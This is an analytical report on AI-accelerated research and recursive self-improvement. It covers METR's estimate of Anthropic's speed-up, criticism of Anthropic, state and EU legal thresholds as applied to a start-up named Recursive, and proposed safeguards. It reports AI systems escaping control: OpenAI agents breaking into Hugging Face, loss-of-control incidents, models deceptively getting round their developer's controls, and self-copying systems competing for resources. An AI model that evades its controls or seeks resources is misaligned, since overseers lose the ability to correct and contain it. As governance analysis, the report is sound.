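On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow its development of more capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagreed with it. Nvidia is one of Recursive's investors.

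Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told the Associated Press that developers were getting closer to full autonomy, which he called "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". According to the Associated Press article, which Fortune published as *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), his main reason is that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people.

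In the same article, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun took a calmer view, saying that earlier attempts to have models improve new AI systems had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Aguirre believed the companies were now much closer to such leaps. Neither could settle the matter with the information public in September. A rising share of work done by AI shows that people are delegating more, but not how hard or original that work is.

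In *What "RSI" means*, Scribner (2026) reported that critics considered the milestone mainly a matter of automated coding. He also described a fear that if AI systems can copy themselves, those best at acquiring money and computing power could spread fastest, much as natural selection favours organisms that reproduce. This bears on Recursive's approach because the company takes evolution as its model. In its published work, however, the company decides what the search rewards, and losing candidates drop out. Scribner's scenario would need systems that compete for resources outside the company's control. The risk is a good reason to keep such a search well contained and never to reward a system for gaining access or resources.

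### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence so far in the argument about speed came in November from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

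The most precise number for the speedup comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

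METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would have worked about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR learned that most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, not working autonomously. So the doubling suggests that a developer can speed up a great deal while people still direct the research, not that a closed loop works. That slightly weakens the case for taking people out.

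The estimate has several weaknesses, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.
- In informal polls, staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.
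- METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times and it wasn't confident in it.

The error could also go the other way, since automating more of the research could speed things up further.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which is the biggest problem for outsiders. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details, including from Recursive, which would be among the companies best able to use them. But withholding them leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

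METR has some independence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. It also concluded, unfavorably for Anthropic, that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubted many readers' interpretation of the numbers. He pointed out that developers now train models with rewards for answers a computer can check, which explains much of the models' progress in code and mathematics. That progress may not carry over to the judgement a system needs to improve itself. He also expected a closed loop to run out of variety, because a swarm of agents is usually many copies of one model, which tend to choose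 similar tasks.

His first point supports Yang's. His second is weaker against Recursive than against most developers, because an archive of varied results is meant to prevent the problem he describes. But an archive can't make the judge more reliable or supply knowledge that none of the models has.

### The campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). It announced a statement signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, among others. The signatories called for curbs on Anthropic's political influence and urged people to reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance".

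Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies. He accused its executives of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage. Aguirre wanted the company to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

The charge of inconsistency has some merit. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and METR found in November that his company was going about twice as fast as before. Anthropic answers that stopping alone would achieve little, and its position has at least been public since June. The institute's claim that "experts agree" the work will create uncontrollable systems is weaker, because Thickstun and Yang are also experts and neither takes that view.

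None of this was aimed at Recursive. Anthropic's essay and the institute's announcement don't mention the company, METR's two November reports are about Anthropic alone, and Aguirre's remarks to the Associated Press were about large developers such as Anthropic. Schlak did name Recursive, and Clune gave an interview for the article, but the founders are not known to have replied to the later statements. They may have replied somewhere less prominent, though they have little reason to reply because nobody has accused the company.

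The critics reasonably concentrated on Anthropic because it has far more capable models and a measured speed-up. But their principle doesn't depend on size. Aguirre objects to AI that improves itself autonomously, which is what Recursive exists to build. Recursive has also disclosed much less about its safeguards than Anthropic has, as its launch statements showed, so critics have less to quote against it.

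### The thresholds in state and European law

Three American states have passed safety laws for the most advanced AI, and all three use two measurements, the computing power that went into a model and the developer's annual revenue. The EU's safety rules for general-purpose AI rely on computing power. For legal purposes, computing power is measured in operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training.

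| Law | Computing power for one model | Revenue for the stricter tier | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | From 1 January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, safety rules | 10²⁵, if the model is deployed in the EU | None | Enforcement due from August 2026 |

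The California and EU figures come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes how New York brought its law into line with California's. The same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes that state's law.

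The California and New York laws cover the kind of harm that critics of self-improvement fear. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that both define catastrophic risk identically, and that the definition includes a model evading its developer's control. The harm must be large, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The subject matter therefore fits Recursive, and whether the laws apply depends on whether the company is big enough.

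### Recursive and the computing test

Recursive has published no total for the computing power it uses, but its $410 million deal with Amazon allows a rough calculation. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour. These are round figures, and newer chips do more for the money. Reaching the American threshold would then take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

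at a cost of about $174 million. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high and would cost about $17 million. Recursive could afford to cross either one. Whether it does depends on how it divides the money between models:

| Hypothetical use of computing power | Operations in the largest model | Over the EU line? | Over the states' line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop-sized model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
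| 200 separate experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, costing about $350 million | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| One model costing $50 million | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes, if deployed in the EU | No |
| One model costing half of the Amazon deal | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes, if deployed in the EU | Yes |

The first row uses a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per piece of text. The second row matters most for Recursive. The 200 experiments in it would together use twice the states' threshold, but no single model would come near it. Automated research consists largely of many modest experiments, so a company could spend nearly all of a very large budget on self-improvement without being covered by the laws.

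New York's definition might close part of this gap. The text published by the New York State Senate counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. A system that started with 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training and added 10²⁴ with every update would pass the threshold at its 81st update, or after about a year and a half of weekly updates. The count might restart if a system redesigned itself and trained its replacement from scratch, because a regulator might consider each replacement a new model.

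The EU rules have a different gap, because their definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A released model such as Flint could fall under the Act, though the safety rules would apply only if its training had passed the threshold. The Eureka Machine, the research system that helped build Flint, could stay inside the company and so might not meet the definition.

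### Recursive and the revenue test

The answer is much clearer for the revenue test. Recursive had no product at launch, and Flint is free. The $650 million it raised is investment, which doesn't count toward the $500 million revenue threshold. At $20 a month, the company would need more than two million subscribers for a full year to reach the stricter tier.

The laws also count the revenue of affiliates, and one of Recursive's lead investors belongs to Alphabet, which earns far more than the threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian text, defines companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both. According to GV, Recursive raised the $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, so all the investors in that round together probably own about 14% of the company or slightly less. Alphabet's revenue shouldn't count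 unless one of them has unusual voting rights.

If Recursive trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would therefore enter only California's lower tier. According to Kodama and Chen, the company would then have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including cases where a model deceptively gets around its developer's controls. The deadline would be 24 hours if an incident put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The company would also have to protect staff who reported catastrophic risks.

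Only developers in the stricter tier must publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has published a governance framework to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This duty would fit Recursive better than any other in the law, since most of its risk is internal, but whether it applies depends on the company's sales.

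Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Recursive would not be subject to the audit, for the same reason.

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped an audit requirement and excluded models below the computing threshold during negotiations to address opponents' concerns. But even the original revenue threshold would have missed a company with no sales, as would any other threshold based on revenue.

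### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

There is no comparable federal law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate advanced AI. It has relied on voluntary promises such as September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which large developers agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls.

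Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so these deadlines don't apply to Recursive. However, Nvidia is an investor in Recursive, and Google shares a parent company with GV, another investor. Either Google or Nvidia could ask Recursive for similar safeguards as a condition of further funding, which might work faster than a new law.

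Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*, also from December, describes three major proposals in Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Each bill's definition of the models it regulates would determine whether it covers a developer of Recursive's size. If Congress copied the states' computing threshold, the results would be the same as in the table above.

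| Proposal | Main feature | What it could mean for Recursive, if the definitions included it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluation, and a possible order blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A check on future products, but perhaps not on a research system it never released |
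| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Oversight of the self-improvement loop itself |

The SAFE AI Act fits Recursive's work most closely, because a limit on the growth of capabilities could apply between one version and the next. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and by Clune's estimate, self-improving AI could well arrive before then.

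### OpenAI's reviews as a yardstick

Recursive has few legal duties, so it is largely free to choose its own safeguards. It could adopt those that larger developers have promised. On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now writes safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it is released to the public.

Some of OpenAI's measures need a large organisation, but several don't:

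| OpenAI's commitment | What a company of Recursive's size could do |
|---|---|
| A safety review before each stage | Review each new version before it replaces the old one |
| No live internet access during frontier training | The same, as Prime Intellect did for its 153 research runs |
| Monitoring of all internal use in which models have access to tools | Use automated monitors, with a named person to act on the alerts |
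| Strong models that keep testing the containment | Apply the founders' own methods of automated red teaming |
| Oversight by a committee of its nonprofit foundation's board | Give an outside director the power to stop a run |

The last row would be the hardest for a start-up, because founders usually want to keep control, but it would probably add the most. At present, the people running the experiments would also judge them.

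OpenAI wrote that these requirements slow its releases, and named a model it had held back. Recursive's promise to prioritise safety includes no comparable sacrifice. OpenAI tightened its rules partly in response to its agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued the company over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents involving a loss of control. OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its systems.

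Recursive hasn't reported an incident of this kind, and its systems may be too weak to cause one. It could learn from OpenAI's experience with very little effort. If a company waits for its first accident before adding a review, that accident may be serious.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic warned in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the definition, as thezvi noted in early November.

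In its second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report on the acceleration and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line.

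A threshold that experts can't agree on gives poor warning. A company can decide that it hasn't met a vague standard such as "dramatic", and most of the evidence is confidential. Companies can also change their rules. The Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic of abandoning promises to pause and removing important triggers from its policy earlier in 2026. Even so, the threshold gave METR something definite to examine, and the public learned that an outside reviewer and the company interpreted the same data differently. Recursive has published no threshold that outsiders could examine in this way.

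Recursive couldn't simply copy Anthropic's approach, which depends on measuring acceleration. That requires a record of how fast a company worked before AI took over the research, and Recursive has used AI for research almost from the start. It would do better to set limits on things it can count: how many changes its system may adopt without a person's approval, how long it may run between reviews, and how much more capable one version may be than the last before someone outside the project must approve it. An auditor could also check these limits more easily than a claim about speed.

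### Whether size or capability should decide

There is a good case for lighter rules for small laboratories. A company with 25 employees can't support a compliance department, and if it had to meet the same demands as OpenAI, it might never get started, which would leave the largest developers with less competition. Most start-ups build harmless products, and a regulator that inspected them all would have little time left for the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe. *SB 53 FAQs* defends the Californian law partly on the ground that it puts no new rules on early-stage start-ups.

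Numerical thresholds are also predictable. A developer can estimate the computing power a model will need before training begins, and it knows its own revenue at the end of the year. But it can't know what a new system can do before building and testing it, and the tests may miss something. A law based only on capability could therefore leave a small company unsure whether it was breaking the rules.

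But computing power is only a rough measure of capability, and it becomes less accurate as methods improve. If a new method made training ten times more efficient, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that takes 10²⁶ today, and so fall below the states' threshold. METR's report shows that this is a practical concern, since Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Recursive's purpose is to find better methods, and the more it succeeds, the less useful the threshold will be for judging how dangerous its systems are.

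Revenue is an even worse measure. Recursive had $650 million and could certainly afford an audit, though revenue makes some sense as a guide to which companies can. A company that does internal research could also have the most capable AI in the world and remain in the lower tier as long as it sold nothing.

People who argue for lighter rules on small developers usually assume that those developers' systems are also small and predictable. Clune and his co-authors described them that way in Science when they called for light treatment. A search designed to keep surprising its makers doesn't fit that description, even if the company running it is tiny.

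Legislators could keep the present thresholds for ordinary models and add a few light duties for any developer whose AI changes itself without a person approving each change. The developer might have to tell a regulator that it is doing this, name somebody who can stop it, and report whenever the system gets round its controls. Stricter duties, such as an outside audit, would begin when tests showed a dangerous capability or when the system started to replace itself with better versions. Complying would at first take a start-up a few days of work. Defining when an AI changes "itself" would be difficult, since plenty of ordinary software now updates its own settings. A careless definition would cover thousands of companies that have nothing to do with superintelligence.
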